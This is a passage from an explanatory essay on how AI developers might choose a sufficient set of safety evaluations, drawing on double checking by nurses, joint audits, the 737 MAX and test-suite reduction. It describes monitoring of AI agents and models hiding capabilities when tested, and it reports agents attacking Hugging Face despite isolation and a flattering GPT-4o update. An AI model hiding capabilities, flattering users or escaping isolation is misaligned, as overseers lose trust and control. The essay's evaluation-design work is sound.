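*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. Only one of the three good studies showed a significant reduction. The 2026 trial supports double checking somewhat more, at least when the nurses are experienced and actually work separately.

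### Two auditors, one set of accounts

Some countries have made listed companies hire two audit firms, which share the work and sign a single opinion. In *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) modelled the firms' incentives. They concluded that two big firms would produce evidence as precise as one big firm, but that a big firm paired with a small one would produce less precise evidence because of free-riding between them.

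Denmark offers a test because it stopped requiring joint audits on 1 January 2005. *From joint to single audits* examined companies' accounts from 2005 to 2007 for abnormal accruals, which are adjustments to reported profit that a company's ordinary business doesn't explain. It found no evidence that one big firm did better or worse than two firms, and most of the finance chiefs it surveyed thought the quality was the same. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, found that joint audits in Denmark were associated with higher fees.

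France has required joint audits since 1966. *Mandatory joint audit and audit quality* compared large French companies with large companies elsewhere in Europe and found similar accruals. The French accounts may have been worse on another measure, how often a company's profit just beat a target.

In some studies, companies that voluntarily hire a second auditor look better, as did the optional checks in Sydney. But companies that volunteer for more scrutiny may have had cleaner accounts anyway.

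These results suggest that paying a second firm to share an audit does little to improve it, but they can't show that auditors became less careful. Abnormal accruals are a crude sign of what an auditor missed, and two firms that divide the work aren't checking the same things twice. Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander note in *Who's Watching?* that the European Commission expected joint audits to make auditors more sceptical by making them more accountable, but that research on past audits doesn't support this.

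### The Boeing 737 MAX

The certification of the 737 MAX is the usual example of shared responsibility going wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers do much of the certification work on its behalf. The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but important certification documents still described the weaker version. Two planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

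An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. So MCAS had little more than one checker, although it appeared to have two. An outside evaluator who approves a developer's summary without seeing the tests behind it would be in the same position as the FAA.

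The case is weaker evidence that a second checker makes the first careless. A congressional investigation in 2020 put much of the blame on commercial pressure and on Boeing withholding information, rather than on engineers who expected the FAA to catch their mistakes. The case also shows how hard it can be to hold anyone responsible afterwards. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA, but a jury acquitted its former chief technical pilot.

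### What is known about AI evaluators

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI evaluators become less careful when they know about each other. Developers do cite outside tests in their launch documents. Anthropic cited outside tests on AI research when it released Claude Opus 5.5, but it had also run its own, so the citation doesn't show that it did less testing. It also released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo, which suggests that it wasn't relying on one.

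Outside evaluators also rely on developers. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models used data that Anthropic supplied. An error in that data could mislead both organizations, but this shared source of error would exist however hard METR worked.

The closest public example of deference may be OpenAI's decision to launch a GPT-4o update that flattered users, even though its expert testers were uneasy about it. The testers had done their job, but OpenAI misjudged whose evidence to believe. A better second test would not necessarily have changed that decision.

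Evaluators may shirk less than nurses do. A model usually has only a few outside evaluators for each risk, and a public miss would damage the reputation of a small organisation whose main product is its judgment. A developer may also test more carefully if it expects outsiders to publish what it overlooked. But evaluators with ten days and capped access to the model have to leave something out, and a risk that another team is covering is an obvious thing to omit.

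### Remedies that keep the overlap

Developers could give every evaluator a different question. No evaluator could then leave a question to another, but no question would get a second evaluation either. Sometimes this is still an improvement. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, describes a cancer ward where a doctor, a computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists might all calculate a patient's body surface area while nobody checks that the chemotherapy is for the right day. Having one of them check the day instead would take little extra effort and close that gap.

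A developer can keep some overlap between teams by assigning each a different method instead of a different failure to look for. One team might try to get the model to help with a pathogen, while another searches records of internal use for signs that someone has already gotten such help. Each team is solely responsible for its own method, but either could reveal the same failure.

*Blind parallel work* means that neither team sees the other's results before finishing its own. ISMP gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The second nurse then expects to see five units. Blind work prevents this and keeps the full overlap, but it doesn't stop a team from becoming less careful. Some nurses in the 2026 trial did so even though they checked separately.

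It would help more if the teams didn't know how many others there were. Guha cites research in which people facing a volunteer's dilemma cooperated more when they were unsure of the group's size. A developer could tell every evaluator that there may be a second team, and reveal whether there was one once the reports are in. This would be difficult in a field where most evaluators know each other.

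Naming an owner solves the coordination problem. The volunteer's dilemma has other equilibria, in which one particular person always checks and the rest never do. If everyone knows who that person is and the check is perfect, the fault never gets through. Differences between the checkers can help settle who it will be, and Diekmann and Przepiorka (2018), in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, argue that mixed groups do better for this kind of reason. Real checks are imperfect, so an owner who runs the only test loses the benefit of a second one. The owner can keep that benefit by commissioning two tests and answering for the result, but still has to find out whether both teams are trying.

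Publishing disagreements gives the teams a reason to test carefully. In the game, a checker who skips the test faces no consequences if another checker runs it. If reports are public, that checker is embarrassed at missing what a rival found. When the embarrassment is worse than the burden of testing, testing is the better choice, however many others are doing it. The teams can then keep their overlapping tests, provided neither sees the other's findings before publication. Otherwise they could avoid embarrassment by agreeing on their findings in advance. Publication doesn't help with a fault that both teams miss, because nobody finds out about it.

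Planted faults can reveal those misses too. ISMP describes a study that put artificial errors into medication carts and pharmacy orders. Independent checkers found 95% of them, and did as well when busy or late in a shift. The same method could measure an AI evaluator's diligence without reducing the overlap, especially if the evaluator knows that some faults are planted but not which ones.

An experiment with planted faults could test whether evaluators become less careful when they know someone else is checking too. Researchers would give evaluators models with planted faults and tell a randomly chosen half of the evaluators that another team was testing the same models. If evaluators who think they are working alone find 70% of the faults, the experiment would need about 90 attempts to find a fault in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 50%, and about 360 to detect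 a fall to 60%. Planting that many faults in models would be expensive, so researchers might start by planting bad behaviour in transcripts. That would test how well evaluators spot bad behaviour when reading, but not how well they elicit it from a model.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found only four studies of ways to get nurses to follow double-checking rules. Training combined with visual reminders seemed to help, as did audits that used barcode records, but the evaluations of these methods were limited and inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues also warn that researchers often count a documented second check as a success without establishing whether it was independent. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating two signatures on an evaluation as proof of two independent checks.

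## Are AI failure modes known well enough to call any set sufficient?

Even careful evaluators who work independently mostly look for failures that someone has already named. If many failure modes remain unnamed, a developer could meet every limit in a set of evaluations called sufficient and still release faulty models fairly often.

Suppose a developer lists ten failure modes. Each has a 5% chance of being present in a new model, and the developer's tests miss each one 10% of the time. On average, 0.05 listed faults per model get through (10 × 0.05 × 0.10). Suppose there are also five failure modes that nobody listed, each just as likely to be present, and no test happens to reveal them. They add 0.25 faults per model (5 × 0.05), so five-sixths of the faults that get through were never on the list. The developer could halve all its miss probabilities, and the total would fall only from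 0.30 to 0.275. If it instead identified just one of the five unlisted failure modes and tested for it as well as for the others, the total would fall to 0.255. (All these numbers are invented.)

### Why machines are easier to list

Engineers can list a machine's possible failures by studying the machine itself. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, they ask how each part of a system could fail, why, what would happen next and what would prevent the failure. In a *fault tree*, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

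Suppose a cooling system fails if a valve sticks or if both of its pumps break down. The valve sticks once in 1,000 uses, and each pump independently breaks down once in 100. The system then fails about 1.1 times in 1,000 uses (0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose the engineers forgot that a power cut, which happens once in 100 uses, would also stop the cooling. The real failure rate is about 11 in 1,000, ten times their estimate, and better pumps would barely change it.

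Engineers sometimes overlook failure modes too. Few people expected one cloud of volcanic ash to stop all four engines of a 747. But engineers know what each part of a machine is for, and they often have decades of breakdowns to learn from.

A developer can't take a general-purpose model apart in the same way. It consists of billions of numbers, and no single number controls whether it refuses dangerous requests in the way that a valve controls the flow of water. The filters, monitors and account checks around the model do have separate functions, so failure mode analysis should work better for them.

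Ziosi and colleagues say that frontier AI strains methods that engineers developed for bounded and predictable systems. One such method is the *hazard and operability study*, in which engineers apply words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each step of a process. "More pressure" has an obvious meaning for a pipe, but the meaning of "more" is much less obvious for a model that one customer uses to write poems and another uses to run a warehouse.

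The system can also change after the test while the model stays the same. In one automated test of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic more than doubled the model's performance by running it in an experimental scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organises its work). A customer with a better scaffold would be using a more capable system than the evaluators tested. Many products also combine components from several companies, and Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list those components or to say who is responsible where they connect.

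Some researchers are adapting the engineering methods. One group has built nine models of cyberattacks, which break each attack into steps and estimate how much AI would help with each step. A developer could learn a good deal from these models about threats such as ransomware attacks on small firms, but not whether the nine models cover every kind of attack.

### Where the existing lists fall short

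A developer can draw on public lists of AI risks and databases of past incidents. The databases rely largely on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain incidents that attracted attention, which aren't necessarily the most likely or the worst. Koessler and Schuett, whom Ziosi and colleagues cite, recommend lists of risks to reduce blind spots but warn that a list can look more complete than it is. Companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, such as help with weapons or AI research. They are less systematic about the tools people connect to the model and the settings where people use it.

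Ziosi and colleagues caution that where they list few open problems in an area, researchers may know too little about it to say what the problems are. The same could be true of a developer's list of failure modes. If it has twenty entries under hacking and two under manipulation, the reason may be that the company employs more experts in hacking than in manipulation.

For misuse, a list has to include every route to harm that a malicious person could find. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify that assumption with help from outside experts, though it would be hard if the attacker were a government. For harm that a model causes by itself, the list also has to include routes that only the model would notice. Their 2024 paper considers several assumptions of this kind:

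| Assumption | Can a developer justify it for misuse? | For harm by the model itself? |
|---|---|---|
| The list of threats from this model is complete | Possibly | Much harder |
| A model that fails the stand-in task can't do the real one | Possibly, with a lot of expert knowledge | Unclear how |
| The list of threats from the next model is complete | Not yet | No |

Developers also count on lesser abilities appearing as a warning before dangerous ones, with enough time in between to stop. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can rigorously justify either expectation, because nobody can reliably predict the order in which abilities will appear or the time between them. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.6 gives this worry some support, because the model showed signs of cybersecurity abilities that Anthropic had expected only further in the future.

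Evaluations have failure modes of their own, and the list of those is incomplete too. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) went through the documentation of 26 well-known benchmarks one at a time, recording each new way they noticed that a benchmark could mislead its users, and possible remedies. Their catalogue, BenchRisk, has 57 failure modes and 196 remedies. For example, developers might run a benchmark as often as they like until they learn to beat it, or its authors might use a language model to write the questions, which could favour that model.

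The catalogue of benchmark failure modes was still growing when the researchers stopped adding to it. To check its coverage, they deliberately added no failure modes for three of the benchmarks, and those three had problems it didn't include, such as doubts about whether a simulator was realistic. A benchmark is much simpler than a frontier model, so it would be surprising if anyone had a complete list of the model's failure modes.

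BenchRisk also scores how well each benchmark guards against the known problems. On comprehensiveness, no benchmark scored above 59 out of 100, and 16 had done nothing to avoid defining their task too broadly to cover reasonably well. The scores rest on expert judgment, and when five of the researchers separately rated one benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies. A BenchRisk author also helped create the benchmark with the best average score.

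### Tests that models have outgrown

Listing the right failure is of little use if the test for it no longer works. A test is *saturated* when models score so well that developers can no longer learn what they need to know from it. Anthropic's system cards from 2026 describe saturation in several areas.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It had planned to rule this out with benchmark tasks, but the model had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could have done so. Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card, as quoted in lifearchitect's *The Memo* (2026), that most of the automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy". (ASL-4 was the next level of protection in Anthropic's safety policy.) Anthropic wrote that its decision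 was "primarily informed by qualitative impressions" of the model's work on long tasks, and by a survey of 16 employees.

None of the 16 employees thought the model could do the job with the scaffolds available then or in the near future, though some thought it could with a powerful enough one. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they could all be wrong for the same reason. They all worked for the company that built the model and had probably seen it succeed and fail at similar tasks.

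Anthropic also said that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its hacking tests and that it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress. The model solved nearly every exercise in one benchmark when given 30 attempts at each. It solved 66% of the exercises in another on its first attempt, which seems to leave some room to measure improvement.

On weapons, the list itself was part of the problem. Anthropic said it had a "limited understanding" of who the attackers might be, which abilities mattered and how those abilities would create real danger, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. A government institute might have that information, so it could help improve the list as well as run more tests.

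By September, Anthropic had stopped running its automated tests of AI research. Anthropic repeated in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that its confidence on this risk had fallen, partly because "our most concrete task-based evaluations have saturated". A version of the model without safeguards scored in the danger range on a test of its ability to run influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

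These tests could rule out a danger only while models were failing them. A model that can't finish a four-hour programming task almost certainly can't replace a researcher, but finishing the task doesn't show that it can. Once a test is saturated, every new model passes it. A developer that treats each pass as a sign of danger can't release anything, and one that ignores the passes has in effect removed the test from its set. A set that was sufficient for last year's model can therefore become insufficient for this year's, even if the tests stay the same.

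Mowshowitz, in his review *Claude Opus 5* (2026), accepted that the model was about as capable as one Anthropic had already assessed, but he disliked that the company was "going on vibes" about autonomy and showed no signs of fixing it. This criticism is a little harsh, at least for the later Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also used internal measures of the speed of its research and an index of the model's general ability, and METR's outside tests supported its conclusion. But Anthropic redacted many of the internal measures from its public report, so most readers can't judge how good they are.

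Human experts can assess abilities that a saturated test can no longer measure, but they don't always agree. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone plan an attack, two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero. Anthropic relied heavily on such expert exercises to conclude that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. It said its automated biology tests were necessary but not sufficient, and it plans to drop one because it doubts that the scores show whether the model's designs would work in a laboratory.

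### Estimating what nobody has found

Overlapping evaluations can help a developer estimate how much it is missing. Suppose two evaluators find 20 and 15 flaws, as in the earlier example, but only six are on both lists instead of 10. The first evaluator found 40% of the second's flaws, so its own 20 are probably about 40% of the total, if the second's list is a fair sample:

20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

They found 29 different flaws between them, so an estimated 21 remain undiscovered. The method is called *capture–recapture*, and ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They tag one catch, put it back, and count the tagged fish in the next catch.

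The result depends heavily on the number of shared flaws:

| Flaws on both lists | Estimated total | Found by at least one evaluator | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 8 | 38 | 27 | 11 |
| 6 | 50 | 29 | 21 |
| 4 | 75 | 31 | 44 |
| 2 | 150 | 33 | 117 |
| 0 | No estimate | 35 | No estimate |

If the model had 50 flaws and the evaluators worked independently, chance could easily make the number of shared flaws four or eight instead of six. The count also depends on whether people treat two similar reports as the same flaw, such as one that a filter fails in Welsh and another that it fails in languages with few speakers. Both evaluators need to test the same version of the model. If the developer fixes the flaws the first evaluator found before the second starts, the lists will share fewer flaws and the estimate will be too high.

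A bigger problem is that evaluators tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the model actually has 80 flaws, 30 easy and 50 hard. The first evaluator finds half of the easy ones and a tenth of the hard ones, which makes 20. The second is three-quarters as likely to find each kind, which makes 15 on average. The number of flaws they would both find is, on average,

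30 × 0.5 × 0.375 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.075 = 6

These are the same three numbers as before, so the estimate is still 50. But the evaluators have missed 51 flaws instead of 21, and about 42 of those are hard to find.

In this example, a correlation of only about 0.17 between the evaluators' misses is enough to cause an error this large. In the railway signalling experiment, the correlation was higher for pairs who used the same method.

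The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither evaluator could have found. The model could have another 100 that it hides whenever a prompt looks like a test, without changing either list. The developer should therefore treat 21 as a rough minimum when the evaluators use similar methods, but it could be too high when their methods are very different, because their misses may then be negatively correlated.

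A developer can't make an estimate at all if its evaluators never look for the same thing. Suppose one tests for biological risks and another for hacking. They will share no flaws because of how the developer divided the work, and this reveals nothing about how many flaws either missed. (If both had searched the same area and still shared none, that would suggest there are many more to find.)

The cheapest set of evaluations that meets the limits may give each failure mode a single test, but that removes the evidence that could show how much those tests miss. A developer could keep some of that evidence by paying for a second evaluator in one area of risk per release, changing the area each time.

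Even a good estimate would only count flaws. Twenty-one undiscovered flaws might all be minor, or one of them might be catastrophic.

### Keep searching, or make a smaller claim?

Some people conclude from this uncertainty that nobody can justify a minimal set yet, so developers should keep their testing broad and exploratory. A test that seems redundant might reveal a failure nobody had listed, and a developer can't know this before dropping it.

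Barnett and Thiergart don't discuss minimal sets, but their argument supports this view. They think evaluations are worth running even when the assumptions behind them are shaky, but they object to developers using the results to argue that a model is safe without justifying those assumptions to outside experts. If the justification isn't good enough, they want regulators to halt development.

Broad testing has no natural stopping point, though. A developer could always invite another expert or read more transcripts, but every developer stops somewhere. A developer that refuses to define a sufficient set still leaves things out, but may never say what they are or why.

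A developer can claim sufficiency for the risks it has named and hold something in reserve for risks it hasn't named. McGregor and colleagues similarly say that no benchmark can completely cover a general-purpose model, so each should come with a statement of which part it covers well. A developer could claim that its tests are sufficient for a novice with an ordinary account, a particular set of known pathogens, and this version of the model with these tools. Anyone could then see that the claim doesn't cover a trained team with a better scaffold.

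According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU Code of Practice already requires a safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after testing, abilities that evaluators fail to draw out, and safeguards that people get around. Anthropic also kept a margin with Mythos 5.1. It judged that the model couldn't replace the experts needed for a novel weapon, but still restricted help with advanced biology more tightly than it had for weaker models.

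A safety margin works best when the developer knows what the danger is but not how large it is. A bridge built for twice the expected traffic is safe if the forecast was too low, but the extra strength won't help much if nobody thought about ships hitting the piers. For failures that nobody has identified, a developer needs safeguards that work against many kinds of failure, such as cutting a model off from the internet or releasing it to a few users first. These safeguards can fail too, as they did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were supposed to be isolated.

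People may also forget the conditions attached to a claim of sufficiency. A board that hears "sufficient for these twelve risks" may later remember only "sufficient." McGregor and colleagues found that potential users' understanding of the results had been studied for only one of the 26 benchmarks they examined.

The smaller claim of sufficiency seems reasonable for misuse that experts understand well, if the tests aren't saturated and the developer states the claim's conditions clearly. It is much harder to defend for harm that a model causes by itself, because the list of threats is less complete and the tests are less trustworthy. A developer could sensibly claim sufficiency for well-understood misuse while still searching broadly for ways a model could cause harm by itself.

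Better evidence could move this line. Before each release, a developer could give a dated copy of its list to an outside body, which would later check whether each serious incident was on it. If many incidents were missing, that would favour broad testing. If 20 incidents in a row were on the list, the developer could be 95% confident that the list misses fewer than about 14% of such incidents, provided future incidents resemble past ones. After 60 in a row, the figure would be about 5%.

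Some incidents will result from gaps in testing rather than gaps in the list of known failure modes. When OpenAI released its GPT-4o update, it already knew that models could flatter people, but its launch tests did not include one for flattery, so looking for unknown failures would not have fixed the problem.

Developers could also give a model to people who haven't seen the list and count how many of the serious problems they find aren't on it. If several searches by different methods found nothing new, the smaller claim would be more convincing. If each search kept adding to the list, as nearly every benchmark did with BenchRisk, it would be too early to drop tests as redundant.

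A more direct experiment would plant kinds of faults that aren't on the list. Half the evaluators would work through the list, while the other half explored freely for the same amount of time. If the explorers found many more of the planted faults, broad testing would be worth its cost. If neither group found many, the developer would do better to spend its money on safeguards that work even when nobody has identified the failure.

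## Choosing a set, with a worked example

A developer that can't list every failure mode still has to decide which evaluations to pay for. It can build a method for choosing them from existing work in three fields. Safety engineers tie evidence to specific claims, mathematicians have studied how to cover a list of needs at the lowest cost, and software testers have argued since the 1990s about what they lose when they shrink a set of tests.

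The procedure below illustrates one way to combine these parts. It is not an established standard, and every number in the worked example is invented.

1. State the safety claims that the evaluations have to support.
2. List the failure modes that would make each claim false.
3. Estimate how often each available evaluation would reveal each failure mode, and what it would cost.
4. Find the cheapest combination that meets the limit for every failure mode.
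5. Check whether that combination still works if several evaluations miss together or evaluators become less careful.
6. Name someone to answer for each failure mode, and decide which events call for new tests.

### Start with the claim

Safety-critical industries have long used *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough.

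OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because the way new abilities emerge makes a safety argument harder to make for AI models than for aircraft or reactors. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release.

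Stating the claims first makes it easier to see which evaluations a developer needs. In September, Apollo Research published principles for embedded evaluations that centre on claim-based, publicly reported assessments. The first of the four claims it will assess at OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes them, is that "training did not incentivize subversion". Checking this requires training records. Checking the third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, requires records of that use. A virology quiz, however good, would support neither claim, so a developer choosing evaluations for these claims would leave it out, but would need it for a claim about weapons.

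Knowing the claim also helps readers interpret a result. OpenAI says in its guidance on third-party evaluations that the most useful reports specify which claim the test setup was designed for, since a model's score can change with its scaffold.

Gekker and colleagues describe how to get from a decision to a test. In their example, a decision-maker has to decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The only concern is developers who already work at these facilities. These insiders know their target, so the evaluators don't need to test whether the model can research it from outside. They concentrate on whether the model can help an attacker move between computers inside the network, and they set the danger threshold at doing so undetected by standard security software.

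Each of these choices removes tests that the decision doesn't depend on. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold before they see any results, because a dispute does more damage once a release is waiting on it. They concede that it is usually impossible to list every threat in advance, and recommend revising the list as the work goes on.

A claim can help set the limit too. Suppose a developer wants to claim that there is at most about a 1% chance that its model hides a dangerous capability. Before testing, it put the chance at 5%. If the evaluations would all miss such a capability with probability *m*, and a sound model always tests clean, the chance that remains after a clean set of results is

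0.05*m* / (0.05*m* + 0.95)

With *m* at 20%, this comes to just over 1%, so detecting 80% of hidden capabilities is roughly enough. If the developer had started with a 20% chance, the same evaluations would leave a chance of almost 5%, and the developer would need to detect about 96% of hidden capabilities to get down to 1%. Whether an 80% detection rate is enough therefore depends on how likely a hidden capability was before testing.

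### Four failure modes and six evaluations

Suppose a developer has stated its claims and listed four failure modes that would make them false:

- The model has a dangerous capability that it hides or that testers fail to draw out.
- An agent does something harmful during development, such as breaking into another company's computers.
- The safeguards against misuse are weak.
- The model starts behaving badly after an update.

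The developer could buy any of six evaluations. The table lists each evaluation's cost, in arbitrary units, and its chance of revealing each failure mode if that mode were present.

| Evaluation | Hidden capability | Harm in development | Weak safeguards | Bad update | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 Internal capability tests | 70% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 2 |
| E2 External capability tests | 60% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 3 |
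| E3 Internal review of training logs | 20% | 80% | 0% | 10% | 3 |
| E4 Embedded evaluator | 30% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 4 |
| E5 External safeguard tests | 10% | 0% | 70% | 10% | 3 |
| E6 Monitoring after release | 20% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 3 |

Planting faults is probably the best way for a real developer to get these percentages. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies report what share of fake attack transcripts reach a human reviewer and what share of those the reviewer escalates. If 80% reach a reviewer and the reviewer escalates 75% of them, the monitoring catches 60% overall. This figure is a useful estimate for real attacks only if the fakes resemble them.

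Costs are easier to estimate, though developers can leave a lot out. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser et al.) reports that testing several agents on the ExploitBench benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. That doesn't include the engineers who build and maintain the testing environment. A developer should also account for delay, its safety staff's time and the danger of the test itself.

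### Finding the cheapest combination

In a simplified version of the problem, each evaluation either always reveals a given failure mode or never does. The developer wants to cover every failure mode on the list for the least money, a problem called *weighted set cover*. A spreadsheet can check all 64 combinations of six evaluations, but forty evaluations have about a trillion combinations, and there is no known fast method that always finds the cheapest one that covers the list.

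The usual shortcut is *greedy choice*, which repeatedly adds the evaluation that costs least per newly covered failure mode until every failure mode on the list is covered. The resulting set can cost more than necessary. Suppose a biology test costs 1, a hacking test costs 2, and a broad test covering both subjects costs 2.4. A greedy developer picks the biology test first, because it costs 1 per subject and the broad test costs 1.2. Only hacking is then left to cover, so the developer picks the hacking test, which is cheaper than the broad one. The two tests cost 3 in total, while the broad test alone would have cost 2.4.

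Václav Chvátal proved in 1979 that if no evaluation covers more than *n* failure modes, the greedy choice costs at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* times as much as the cheapest set that covers every failure mode. For *n* = 4, that is about 2.1 times as much.

Real evaluations reveal failures only some of the time, so plain set cover doesn't quite fit. If "covering" a failure mode meant revealing it at least 80% of the time, nothing in the table would cover hidden capabilities or weak safeguards, and the problem would have no solution. But several partial evaluations can meet the limit together. If their misses are independent, the developer multiplies the miss probabilities. For hidden capabilities, the internal capability tests, the log review, the safeguard tests and the monitoring all miss

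0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.173

of the time, so together they reveal about 83%.

The developer can apply greedy choice by counting how many times each evaluation halves the chance of a miss. Reducing that chance from 100% to 20% takes about 2.3 halvings. For hidden capabilities, the internal capability tests provide 1.7 halvings, and the other three evaluations in the calculation add about 0.8. At each step, the developer buys the evaluation that adds the most halvings per unit of cost, not counting halvings beyond the 2.3 that each failure mode needs. It would buy monitoring first, then the internal capability tests, the log review and finally the safeguard tests.

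These four evaluations cost 11 in total. They reveal 83% of hidden capabilities, 86% of harm in development, 88% of weak safeguards and 87% of bad updates. Checking all 64 combinations confirms that no cheaper set works, so greedy selection finds the best set in this case.

Only five of the 64 combinations meet the limit, and all five include the log review, the safeguard tests and the monitoring. Two of the five are minimal. One is the set that costs 11. The other costs 16 and replaces the internal capability tests with the external capability tests and the embedded evaluator.

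The invented costs have little effect on which set is better. The second set would be better for the developer only if the internal capability tests cost more than 7, instead of 2. The detection rates matter far more and are much harder to find out.

### Shrinking a test suite

Software developers have a similar problem. They often rerun thousands of tests after every change, and many of the tests run the same code. *Test-suite reduction* means finding a smaller group of tests that still runs every part of the program that the full suite runs. This is set cover with lines or branches of code in place of failure modes.

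In *Effect of Test Set Minimization on Fault Detection Effectiveness* (1995), Wong, Horgan and colleagues minimized test suites for ten common Unix programs containing planted faults. The smaller suites caught almost as many faults as the full ones. But in *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Minimization on the Fault Detection Capabilities of Test Suites* (1998), Rothermel, Harrold and colleagues studied seven other programs and found that minimization could severely reduce a suite's ability to catch faults.

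The two experiments' results may differ partly because some faults are much harder to catch than others. The programs in the 1998 experiment had been screened to remove faults that many tests could catch. Suppose a developer keeps 20 of 100 tests, chosen at random. Those 20 will almost certainly catch a fault that 30 of the original tests would catch. The chance falls to about 49% for a fault that three of the original tests would catch, and to 20% for a fault that only one would catch. Both results could therefore be correct for the faults each experiment used.

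The 1998 result seems more relevant to frontier AI, because few tests can reveal the failures that worry people most. A test can run a faulty line of code without revealing the fault, which may appear only with unusual inputs. Similarly, two evaluations labelled "cybersecurity" can overlap completely on a chart even though one catches a failure the other never would. The table in the worked example therefore needs detection rates instead of ticks.

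*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares fourteen ways of choosing a small part of a benchmark for AI agents, using published results from ten benchmarks with between 12 and 101 agents on each. Each method had to pick tasks without running the agent being tested or looking at past results. The chosen tasks could be used either to estimate the agent's score on the whole benchmark or to find as many of the tasks it fails as possible.

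No method was best at both. The most successful method for estimating the overall score grouped tasks by attributes such as subject and length, then took one from each group in turn. For the model GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, running 100 tasks chosen this way cost $47, compared with $225 for the full set. The estimate was within 0.8 percentage points of the true score. But on a set of competitive programming problems, the same method was typically off by about 14 points, compared with 4 for choosing tasks at random.

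Running the tasks that another language model judged hardest found more failures than choosing tasks at random. GPT 5.2 Codex failed 136 tasks on the full benchmark. The 100 tasks judged hardest included 53 of those failures, fewer than half, while 100 random tasks included about 27.

But the hard tasks gave too low an estimate of the model's ability, since it solved 47% of them and about 73% of the whole benchmark. This would be a serious problem in a test of dangerous capabilities, where a low score looks reassuring. A developer that ran only the hardest hacking tasks to save money could easily conclude that its model was less dangerous than it is.

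Asgari and colleagues chose tasks within one benchmark at a time, which is much easier than choosing between an outside red team and a review of training logs. The failures in their data were also mostly unfinished tasks, not harmful acts. Still, a developer should decide whether it wants to measure a known ability or find unknown faults before it cuts any tests, because the best set of tests for one purpose can be bad for the other.

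### When two evaluations miss together

The cost of 11 depends on the assumption that the evaluations miss independently. In the example, the developer's own staff run both the capability tests and the log review. Suppose that 20% of the time, a shared problem makes both worthless. For example, the company recording software that both teams rely on might drop part of every transcript.

For hidden capabilities, the developer then depends on the safeguard tests and the monitoring 20% of the time, and these miss 72% of such faults between them (0.9 × 0.8). The rest of the time, all four evaluations work as before and miss 17.3%. The overall chance of a miss is

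0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.173 = 0.282

so the four now reveal only about 72% of hidden capabilities, and the same method gives about 72% for harm in development. The set fails on both. It would have failed on hidden capabilities even if the shared problem had occurred only 5% of the time.

Adding the embedded evaluator raises the two figures to 80% and 89%, and the cost to 15. No cheaper combination meets the limit under these assumptions. The external capability tests would cost less, but they rarely reveal harm in development, so the figure for that failure mode would still be only 75%.

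The repair works only if the embedded evaluator doesn't have the same problem. Someone who works inside the company and reads the same incomplete transcripts probably does. If the problem disables the embedded evaluator too, detection falls below the limit again.

| Situation | Hidden capability | Harm in development | Weak safeguards | Bad update | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four evaluations, all independent | 83% | 86% | 88% | 87% | 11 |
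| Same four, with a problem shared by E1 and E3 | 72% | 72% | 87% | 86% | 11 |
| E4 added, unaffected by the problem | 80% | 89% | 90% | 87% | 15 |
| E4 added, also affected | 76% | 79% | 89% | 87% | 15 |

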